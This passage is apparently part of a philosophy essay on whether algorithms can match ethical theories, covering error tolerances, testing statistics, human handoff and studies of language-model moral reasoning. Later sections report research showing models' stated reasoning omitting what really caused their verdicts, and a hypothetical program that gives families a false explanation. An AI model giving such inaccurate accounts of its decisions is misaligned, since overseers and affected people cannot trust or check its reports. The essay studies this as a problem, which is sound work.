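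The obvious substitute is to count violations of each duty separately. If the theory ranks its duties by seriousness, we can compare two machines' counts by strict priority, as in the ambulance case. If it doesn't, we can't compare some pairs of machines, such as one that tells ten lies and one that breaks ten promises.

It also helps to separate two kinds of error. A machine can permit a forbidden act, or forbid a permitted one. Compare a program that wrongly permits one lie and wrongly forbids 999 harmless jokes with a program that wrongly permits 999 lies and forbids one joke. They have the same share of agreement, but someone who believes in an absolute duty not to lie will much prefer the first, since nobody has a duty to tell jokes. (Forbidding a permitted act is more serious when the only alternatives are themselves violations.)

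Someone must still decide how many violations are acceptable, and an absolutist seems able to answer only "none". A program with a one-in-a-million chance of violating a duty in each decision has about a 63% chance of violating it at least once in a million decisions. An absolutist may refuse to switch it on. But a person doing the same job would also make mistakes, and a ban on every risk of killing someone would forbid driving an ambulance. An absolutist theory therefore needs a further principle about acceptable risks of violation to determine whether a fallible machine is close enough.

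### Stenseke's objection

Computer scientists often replace an exact method with an approximate one that guarantees a result within some distance of the best. Stenseke objects that this distance may still be very large, so anyone who relies on the guarantee has to say what distance is acceptable and why. A relief agency that could save 1,000 lives might use a fast method that always achieves at least half of the best result. The method would meet that guarantee even if 500 people died who could have been saved. A guarantee of 99% would still allow ten avoidable deaths here, and 10,000 in a programme that could save a million.

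One reply is that an act only has to be permissible, so a machine needn't find the best one. Stenseke answers that this leaves the problem unsolved. If "permissible" means "near enough to the best", someone still has to justify the cut-off. If it means something else, and the machine only approximates which acts are permissible, someone has to justify its margin of error too.

The objection shows that Hale's claim is incomplete, since his abstract states no tolerance, but it leaves open whether one could be justified. There are at least three places to look for a justifiable tolerance.

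One possible standard is human performance, which *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses to judge self-driving cars. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Matching people is a natural minimum, because replacing them with something worse needs a special excuse. But the average driver is a low standard. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, so a car that only matched the average would probably be more dangerous than a sober driver. The benchmark is also uncertain, because drivers don't report every crash. Allowing for unreported crashes raises the crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. There is no comparable record for moral verdicts, and people may do very badly by a demanding theory. Most of us regularly spend money on ourselves that would do more good elsewhere, so a machine could match us and still be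 far from act utilitarianism.

**A legal or safety standard.** *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) mentions two engineering standards, IEC 61508 and EN 50129, that accept statistical evidence from a system's operation. A standard is useful because engineers, regulators and the public know it in advance. However, these two concern dangerous malfunctions, and a machine can give a wrong moral verdict while every part works as designed. Standards also contain conventions that need their own defence. Kalra and Paddock note that many fields require 95% or 99% confidence in a test result, while the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components.

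A utilitarian can judge whether a program is close enough by its effect on well-being. If staff deciding by hand would lose 60 lives in a million decisions, a program that loses 10 is worth using. Suppose that another £5 million would cut the program's losses from 10 lives to 5, but would save 50 lives if the hospital spent it on vaccines. The hospital would then do more good by buying the vaccines and leaving the program as it is. On this view, a procedure is close enough when any further improvement would use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

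For utilitarianism, this last answer meets Stenseke's objection, because the threshold follows from the theory rather than from an extra assumption. But it lets a program count as "sufficiently" close even when its choices are far from the theory's. A program that loses 1,000 lives would also be good enough if the staff would lose 5,000 and nobody had anything better. A designer should therefore report the program's regret compared with both the best possible choices and the best available alternative. The answer doesn't help a Kantian, who can't trade violations against vaccines. For theories of duty, the most defensible threshold is probably a separate limit on each kind of violation, at least as strict as the record of a careful person.

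### Bounded Morality

Stenseke suggests judging a procedure against the greatest moral value an agent could achieve with the time, memory and knowledge it has. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal and colleagues develop a similar idea mathematically. They represent a situation as a network in which the nodes are people or other beings that matter morally and the links show who affects whom. An agent with limited resources has to simplify the network by limiting breadth (b), the number of nodes and links it tracks, and depth (H), the number of steps into the future it works out.

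A more detailed model leaves less computation for looking ahead. In the simplest version of their formula, a calculation uses b × (1 + H) units of computation, where b is the number of people plus the number of links between them, and H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For a network of five people with six links, b is 11, and a limit of 120 units lets the agent look nine steps ahead. If it groups the people into three types with two links between them, b falls to 5 and it can look 23 steps ahead.

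Kanwal and colleagues give the example of a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a fifth user who connects the two pairs. The platform can punish only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. Punishment makes a user less extreme immediately but also causes resentment, which fades slowly and spreads through that user's links. They score each policy by the resulting polarisation, with later steps counting for less. Over two steps, punishing all three scores −0.088 and punishing only the extremists scores −0.297, so a planner with a depth of 2 punishes all three. Over the whole future, punishing all three scores −0.955 and punishing only the extremists scores −0.634, because the connector's resentment eventually reaches everyone. The planner's moral regret, the value it loses compared with an agent that has no limits, is about 0.32.

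Too little breadth can cause the same problem. If the platform's model puts the extremists and the connector in one group, the platform has to treat them alike, so it can't punish only the extremists however far ahead it looks. A better simplification puts the extremists in one group and the moderates in another, and keeps the connector separate. This model is smaller than the full network but still yields the best policy with enough depth.

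With a model like this, we can sometimes guarantee a limit on regret in advance. Suppose welfare at each step is always between −1 and 0, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the platform acts only once. Then everything after step H can change a policy's score by at most 0.9^(H+1)/0.1. This limit is about 3.1 when H is 10, which is too loose to be much use, but about 0.00024 when H is 100. Someone who could justify a tolerance of 0.001 would therefore know that an H of 100 is enough.

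The framework doesn't supply that tolerance. It ranks strategies by their expected regret and defines moral progress as lowering that regret on a fixed budget, but a regret of 0.32 has no meaning until someone says how bad polarisation is. More importantly, to isolate the losses that come from limited breadth and depth, Kanwal and colleagues openly assume that the true moral value function and the way the situation develops are known, and that the agent finds the best plan its simplified model allows. Real designers also have to worry about errors in the value function, and an agent that perfectly maximises the wrong function would calculate its regret as zero.

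The assumption also favours one kind of theory. Kanwal and colleagues treat utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics as different ways of saving effort, all judged by how much of the same underlying welfare they achieve. A rule against lying becomes a shortcut that reduces the number of plans to consider. A Kantian would reply that lying is wrong even when it would produce more welfare. The framework can measure how well Kantian rules serve a welfare function, but this doesn't measure how closely a machine's verdicts match those of Kant's theory.

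### What 3,000 correct answers show

Since Rice's theorem rules out a method for checking every possible program, designers who can't prove that their own program is correct have to test it on a sample of cases. If its error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of no errors in n random cases is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. In general, to support a reliability of R with confidence C, a tester needs

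n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

cases without an error, a formula that Kalra and Paddock apply to miles of driving. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offer surgeons a shortcut. If a complication hasn't happened in n operations, and n is more than 30, its rate could still be as high as 3/n. So 3,000 correct answers support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million.

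As Zhao and colleagues explain, 95% confidence here means that if the error rate were above the limit, a test this long would be free of errors at most 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. The calculation also applies only if the program makes no errors in the test. With one error, the tester needs about 4,740 cases to support the same limit. If the designers correct the error and test again, they need new cases, since the program may now get the old ones right only because the designers have seen them.

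A program that passes the test without an error could still do a great deal of harm. An error rate just below 1 in 1,000 means nearly 1,000 errors in a million decisions, and the test doesn't measure whether each error causes an average of 0.01 deaths or one. If the program makes a fatal error once in 10,000 decisions, there is a 74% chance that a test of 3,000 cases will include none. Over a million decisions, it would kill about 100 people. Testers can reduce this risk by drawing a separate sample from the cases with the highest stakes. They also need the right verdict for every test case, so the experts who supply the verdicts have to be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases themselves.

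Showing that an error is very rare takes a great deal of testing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They estimated that this would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take just under 4 million miles without a reported injury.

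Knowledge from outside the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles without a death are enough if engineers already have good reason to be 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than people. If they are only 10% confident of this, they need 476 million. Similarly, a machine that makes moral decisions could need less testing if part of it, such as a filter that blocks certain acts, has been proved to work. But the lower requirement is only as reliable as the prior confidence behind it, which engineers have a motive to overstate.

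### Changed conditions and hostile users

All of these figures apply only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases. Suppose the hospital's program is wrong for 20% of patients who have two particular illnesses at once, and always right for everyone else. If one patient in 1,000 has both illnesses, the overall error rate is 1 in 5,000, and the program has a 55% chance of making no errors on a test of 3,000 cases. The hospital then opens a clinic where one patient in ten has both illnesses. The same program's error rate at the clinic is 1 in 50.

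Changing the program causes a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update can make earlier test results obsolete, and many AI systems are updated all the time. The designers can keep using the tested version until a new one has passed its own test. They can also compare the mix of incoming cases with the mix in the test, but this will reveal a sudden rise in patients with two illnesses only if the records include both illnesses.

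Hostile users are harder to deal with because they choose their cases. If a program is wrong about one in a million of the billion or so ways to fill in the hospital's 30-question form, it gets more than 1,000 forms wrong, and a patient who wants a bed needs only one of them. Someone with a copy of the program could try forms at random and expect to find an error after about a million attempts, which takes a computer very little time. How often the program agrees with the theory then hardly matters compared with how bad its worst disagreement is. Designers can limit the worst disagreement by having staff check the answers on each form, by restricting what the machine may do without approval, or by proving that certain outputs can never occur.

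### Handing cases to a person

A program that makes 1,000 errors in a million decisions might pass 20,000 unclear cases to a doctor. If these include 900 of the cases it would have got wrong, it makes 100 errors in the rest. A doctor who is wrong 1% of the time adds 200, so the total falls to 300. But if the doctor is wrong 5% of the time, perhaps because the cases are difficult for her too, she adds 1,000 errors and the total rises to 1,100. She would also need more than 3,300 hours to review the cases at ten minutes each.

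Which cases the program hands over matters as much as how many. Handing over every case in which the two best acts have nearly the same utility could remove almost every error from the program that errs only near ties, but it would save at most 10 lives. The program that loses a life per error may choose the wrong act by a wide margin, and this rule would then miss the cases where it needs help. Better warning signs are a missing answer, a combination of answers that never came up in testing, or a disagreement between two programs written by different teams.

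People also get worse at stepping in when they seldom have to. Zhao and colleagues warn that as a self-driving car improves, its safety driver is likely to trust it more and pay less attention to the road. They also say it could be dangerous to treat a drop in human takeovers as proof of safety, because takeovers also drop if drivers stop noticing problems. A hospital should therefore check some of the cases that its program did not pass on to a person.

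Handing cases to a doctor also means that the program and doctor together, rather than the program alone, give the same verdicts as the theory. Hale's claim is about computable procedures, and a program combined with a doctor isn't known to be one. The program alone can be sufficiently equivalent to the theory only over the cases it decides itself.

### Conditions for sufficient equivalence

It is plausible that a procedure is sufficiently equivalent to an ethical theory when all of these conditions hold:

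1. The theory gives a definite verdict in every case in the domain.
2. The designers have stated the domain, and the encoding includes every fact that affects the verdicts.
3. They chose a measure of error and a tolerance before testing, and can defend both by the theory's own standards.
4. The procedure finishes before its answer is out of date.
5. A proof, or a large enough test on new random cases with known verdicts, shows that the errors are within the tolerance.
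6. Something limits the worst error, even when a hostile user chooses the input.
7. Someone watches for changes in the cases and repeats the test after every update.
8. Unclear cases go to a person with the time and knowledge to decide them, and a safe default applies until she does.

Suppose a program assigns a hospital's free beds to the patients whose chances of survival would rise the most. This is a simple utilitarian rule, so it gives a verdict whenever the chances are known. Staff fill in a form and check the answers, and the program runs in a fraction of a second. The hospital can compare the program's regret with that of the doctors who used to decide, and test the program on past cases that its designers haven't seen. At worst, a single decision can lead to the deaths of the patients waiting for those beds. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because the estimated chances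 may be wrong and the form may omit something that a full utilitarian theory would count, such as a patient's young children. If the hospital accepts this narrower rule as its standard and keeps checking the estimates, the program can meet all eight conditions.

A general assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks for the public meets few of them. Its developers would have to choose a theory, then state a domain that includes almost anything a person can type. No sample of 3,000 conversations represents next year's conversations, and many users will look for wordings that make it misbehave. At 100 million conversations a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce 100 errors daily. If the assistant can send messages or spend money, there is no obvious limit on how bad the worst errors could be. There would also be far too many unclear cases to pass them all to a person.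 The developers could make the claim plausible for one task at a time. If the hospital used the assistant only to rank patients from the checked form, and blocked its other abilities, it could test the assistant the same way as the bed program.

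## Right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

Suppose the hospital's bed program meets every condition for sufficient equivalence. Some philosophers would still object that it does only part of what ethics asks:

1. Ethics asks us to do the right thing for the right reasons.
2. A procedure that matches a theory's verdicts about acts guarantees only that the machine does the right thing.
3. So a machine that matches those verdicts may still fail to do what ethics asks.

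The conclusion follows from the premises. How much it matters for Hale's claim depends on why the reasons behind an act are important.

### Moral worth

Kant thought that only acts done from duty have moral worth. The shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business therefore fails the test, and so do people who help others simply because they enjoy making them happy.

Two recent philosophers, Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, hold that an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that helping a runaway is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck's act has moral worth because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. The shopkeeper fails this test too, because profit isn't what makes a fair price right.

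A machine without a will can't act from duty in Kant's sense, but it might come closer to meeting the newer standard. The bed program chooses a patient because her chance of survival would rise the most, at least in the sense that it would have chosen someone else if the numbers had been different. Whether this counts as acting for a reason depends on whether responding to the numbers in this way is enough, or whether the agent must also believe or care about something.

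### Soldiers who obey the rules of war

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that sensitivity is not enough. They discuss autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to kill without a human decision. Their first objection is that such weapons lack moral judgement, because nobody can write morality down as rules. Their second is that the weapons couldn't act for the right reasons, even though they might decide as well as soldiers do. To act for a reason, an agent must have something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act, or the fact must at least seem important to the agent. Purves and colleagues think machines meet neither condition.

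Purves and colleagues support this with two imaginary soldiers. One hates the enemy's ethnic group and joins a just war to kill its members, but attacks only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules of war although he doesn't respond to moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, and Purves and colleagues think that a policy of using autonomous weapons would be like deliberately recruiting an army of sociopaths.

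They conclude that there is always a serious reason against such weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept that this reason counts against a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians but not against an ordinary one, which doesn't choose its victims. But they add that the first mine would be better at sparing civilians.

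*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, a 2022 reply, points out that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. It argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Whether that is true depends on how bad wrong reasons are. Suppose an act scores 1 if done for the right reason, 0 if done for no reason, and −w if done for a wrong reason. If soldiers have the right reason 90% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, they average 0.9 − 0.1w. The weapon scores 0, so it does better only if w is greater than 9. Someone who thinks killing for no reason is nearly as bad as killing from hatred will still prefer the soldiers. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument of Purves and colleagues as unsound.

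### What the people affected receive

Hale claims only that some procedures are close enough "for practical usage". A patient who gets a bed receives the same treatment however the program reached its decision, and a patient wrongly refused one may die even if the doctor meant well. Even in war, it is hard to identify what difference reasons make. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant.

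Motives do matter to the recipient in some cases. The philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a hospital patient who learns that a friend visited only because he thought it was his duty. The visit is then worth less to the patient, although the friend did what a good friend would do. An apology or a letter of condolence from a machine may disappoint people in the same way. The practical reply is therefore more convincing for tasks like assigning hospital beds than for tasks like comforting the bereaved.

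An ethical theory may also ignore motives when it judges acts. John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. Mill thought the motive affects our opinion of the rescuer but not our judgment of the act. For a utilitarian like Mill, the first premise is therefore about what makes a good agent, and a machine can match all the theory's verdicts about acts without being a good agent. An Aristotelian who includes the agent's reasons in the verdict, as Hurley does with "acted justly", will say that the machine hasn't matched the theory's verdicts.

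### Two programs that pass the same tests

Kant also cared about motives because he thought that an act done from a motive other than duty conforms to duty only by luck. The shopkeeper is honest as long as honesty is profitable. If a customer is a stranger who is leaving town tomorrow, the shopkeeper has no reason to charge a fair price.

The same can happen with machines. Program A is the hospital's bed program. Program B instead gives a free bed to the patient with the highest severity score, on a scale from 0 to 10. In every illness the hospital has treated so far, a bed raises a patient's chance of survival by 4 percentage points for each point of severity. The sickest patient therefore gains the most, so the two programs make the same choice in every test, whether the test has 3,000 cases or three million.

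Then a new illness arrives, and the treatment hardly helps people who are already very ill. The gain still rises by 4 points for each point of severity until it reaches 20 at a severity of 5, but then it falls by 4 points for each further point, reaching zero at 10. One patient has a severity of 5 and another a severity of 9. Program A chooses the first, who gains 20 points. Program B chooses the second, who gains only 4, so it saves 0.16 fewer expected lives.

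Tests on past patients could not have revealed this, but anyone who had read B's code could have predicted it, because B does not take into account how much a patient would gain. The testers could also have discovered it by inventing two patients with the same severity but different gains, since no such pair had ever come to the hospital. A would have chosen the patient who would gain more, and B would have treated the two as tied.

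This argument is harder for Hale to dismiss, because it concerns only verdicts and doesn't assume that good reasons have any value of their own. A and B would give different verdicts in some cases, and their reasons are evidence of which cases those are. If the hospital only ever treated the old illnesses, B's bad reason would do no harm. The evidence isn't conclusive, since A will also choose wrongly if its estimates of the gains are wrong.

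### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which judges exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game to ethics in 2000, partly to avoid disagreements about ethical standards. In their moral Turing test, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the judges can't identify it more often than they would by chance.

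They saw that this tests only conversation, so they considered giving the judges descriptions of what a person and a machine had actually done, without clues to who did what. But a machine might then fail because it behaved noticeably better than the person. In their final version, the comparative moral Turing test, the judges say whether one of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if the judges don't choose it.

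In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) object that even the later versions rely on descriptions of acts. A person can say correctly that helping others is good and never help anyone. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) consider the whole idea inadequate, because a machine that succeeds by imitation may be deceiving its judges or reasoning badly, and may behave worse than it could. They recommend verification instead, in which designers build the machine to decide by norms they have explicitly written into it, then check that this process reliably leads to the right behaviour. A hospital that verified program B this way would notice that its norm was about severity.

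Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends passing the test as a good sufficient condition for acting morally. On this view, a machine that passes acts morally, though one that fails might too. The result depends largely on what the judges ask. A judge could tell A from B by asking about a patient too ill to benefit, but not by asking only about familiar illnesses. The test also compares machines with people, so a machine might pass by sharing their mistakes, and passing wouldn't show that it agreed with any particular theory.

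Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both kinds of test on GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. They used ten short scenarios, such as a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and paired GPT-4's explanation of why each act was or wasn't wrong with the best answer from a group of 68 undergraduates. First, 286 American adults compared the answers without knowing that a machine had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness and trustworthiness, and found no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

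The participants then learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and 80% of them picked out the computer's answer more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, though it had passed the comparative one. Its answers were about 25% longer on average, and 70% of participants mentioned length as a difference. The participants judged finished paragraphs, so their ratings are not evidence of how GPT-4 reached its verdicts.

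### Grading the reasoning

Researchers have begun to test the reasoning of language models as well as their answers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticises existing tests for concentrating on whether models match human judgements. Researchers disagree somewhat about what the tests should measure. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest, has this ability.

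*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in 2026, sets a higher standard. It distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. Program B has moral performance on the old illnesses but lacks moral competence. The researchers consider competence probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. Program A is preferable for the same reason.

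In their roadmap, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their colleagues recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. For the bed programs, an adversarial test might change the severity score but not the gain, to check that the choice stays the same. A confirmatory test might change the gain, to see whether the choice changes when it should. The researchers warn that real moral decisions depend on many considerations, moral and non-moral, whose relevance varies with the context. This makes it much harder to know which changes should affect the choice, and people around the world disagree about which ones should.

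*MoReBench* (2025) grades reasoning directly. Its 53 experts, most of whom had doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. A criterion might require the model to identify a risk to somebody's privacy, or to explain how it weighs competing considerations. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things that good reasoning should avoid. To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite choices in 30 dilemmas. Both sets of arguments fell well short of full marks, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

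The researchers then used a language model to grade what 14 models from 2025 wrote while thinking about half of the dilemmas. The models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those for weighing considerations logically. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, but the results for the individual models average 47.9%.) A model can therefore avoid harmful advice without arguing well. Good scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge didn't predict good scores in moral reasoning.

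For a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the models were told which ethical theory to use. They satisfied 66% of the criteria for Kantian ethics and 65% for Bentham's act utilitarianism, compared with 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Hale's claim depends on how often a model's verdict matches the theory's, but these scores measure only how well the model argues in the theory's style.

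### Rescuing first and explaining later

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size and in their members' age, sex, fitness and social status. In half of the experiment the models reasoned before choosing, and in the other half they explained their choice afterwards. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight based on duty.

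About 53% of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned before choosing, compared with about 62% when they explained their choice afterwards. On average, the reasoning before the choice was almost evenly balanced between consequences and duty. Samway and colleagues describe it as tending to favour duty, but this is true only in comparison with the later explanations.

The models also gave more duty-based reasons when the groups were equal in size, and more consequentialist ones when they weren't. A single theory could produce this pattern, even though it looks like switching between theories. A utilitarian who expects every survivor to have an equally good life will save the larger group and regard two equal groups as tied. The study counts picking at random and treating everyone equally as duty-based reasons, but this utilitarian could give either reason when there is a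 tie. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to more than one theory.

The models' choices also depended on whether they reasoned before or after choosing. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. Each piece of text a language model writes depends on what it has already written, so reasoning written before the choice can influence it, and these averages suggest that it did. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the choice, although it might still describe the cause correctly.

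The reasons a model states may not be the ones that determined its verdict. In a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, models saw several sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". This made them more likely to choose (A) for the next question, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the pattern. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also affect models' moral judgements. A label is not a moral reason, so an argument that cites only moral reasons may leave out part of what caused the verdict.

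*MoReBench* gives two more reasons for caution. For many commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the model's thinking, so a consideration missing from the summary may have been in the full thinking. Smaller models also often outscored larger ones from the same developer, and the researchers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the written reasoning is incomplete even when it is accurate.

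Stated reasoning is therefore fairly weak evidence, on its own, of how a model reached a verdict, and weaker still if the model generated it after the verdict. Testers can get stronger evidence by changing a fact cited in the reasoning and asking again. If a model's stated reason for saving five people is that they were the larger group, it should stop giving that reason, and perhaps choose differently, when the other group has six.

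### Answering for a verdict

A family whose mother was refused a bed will want to know why, perhaps to correct a mistake on her form or challenge the hospital's rule. A verdict alone doesn't help them do either. They will also want someone to answer for the decision. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon wrongly killed a civilian, we couldn't fairly hold anyone responsible, including the commander and the programmers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that military robots, which are certain to make mistakes, should be able to interpret blame and respond to it. More simply, the hospital could name someone in advance to answer for the program's decisions, as it might for a scanner.

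That person needs the real explanation. Suppose the hospital adds a feature to program B that tells each family, "The bed went to the patient who would gain the most from it." For all the old illnesses, the chosen patient would indeed gain the most, but that isn't why B chose her. Neither the families nor a manager who checked the explanations against the medical records could tell. If the hospital keeps each form and the version of the program that processed it, an investigator can enter the same form again with a smaller expected gain for that patient. B will still choose her, which shows that the explanation was false.
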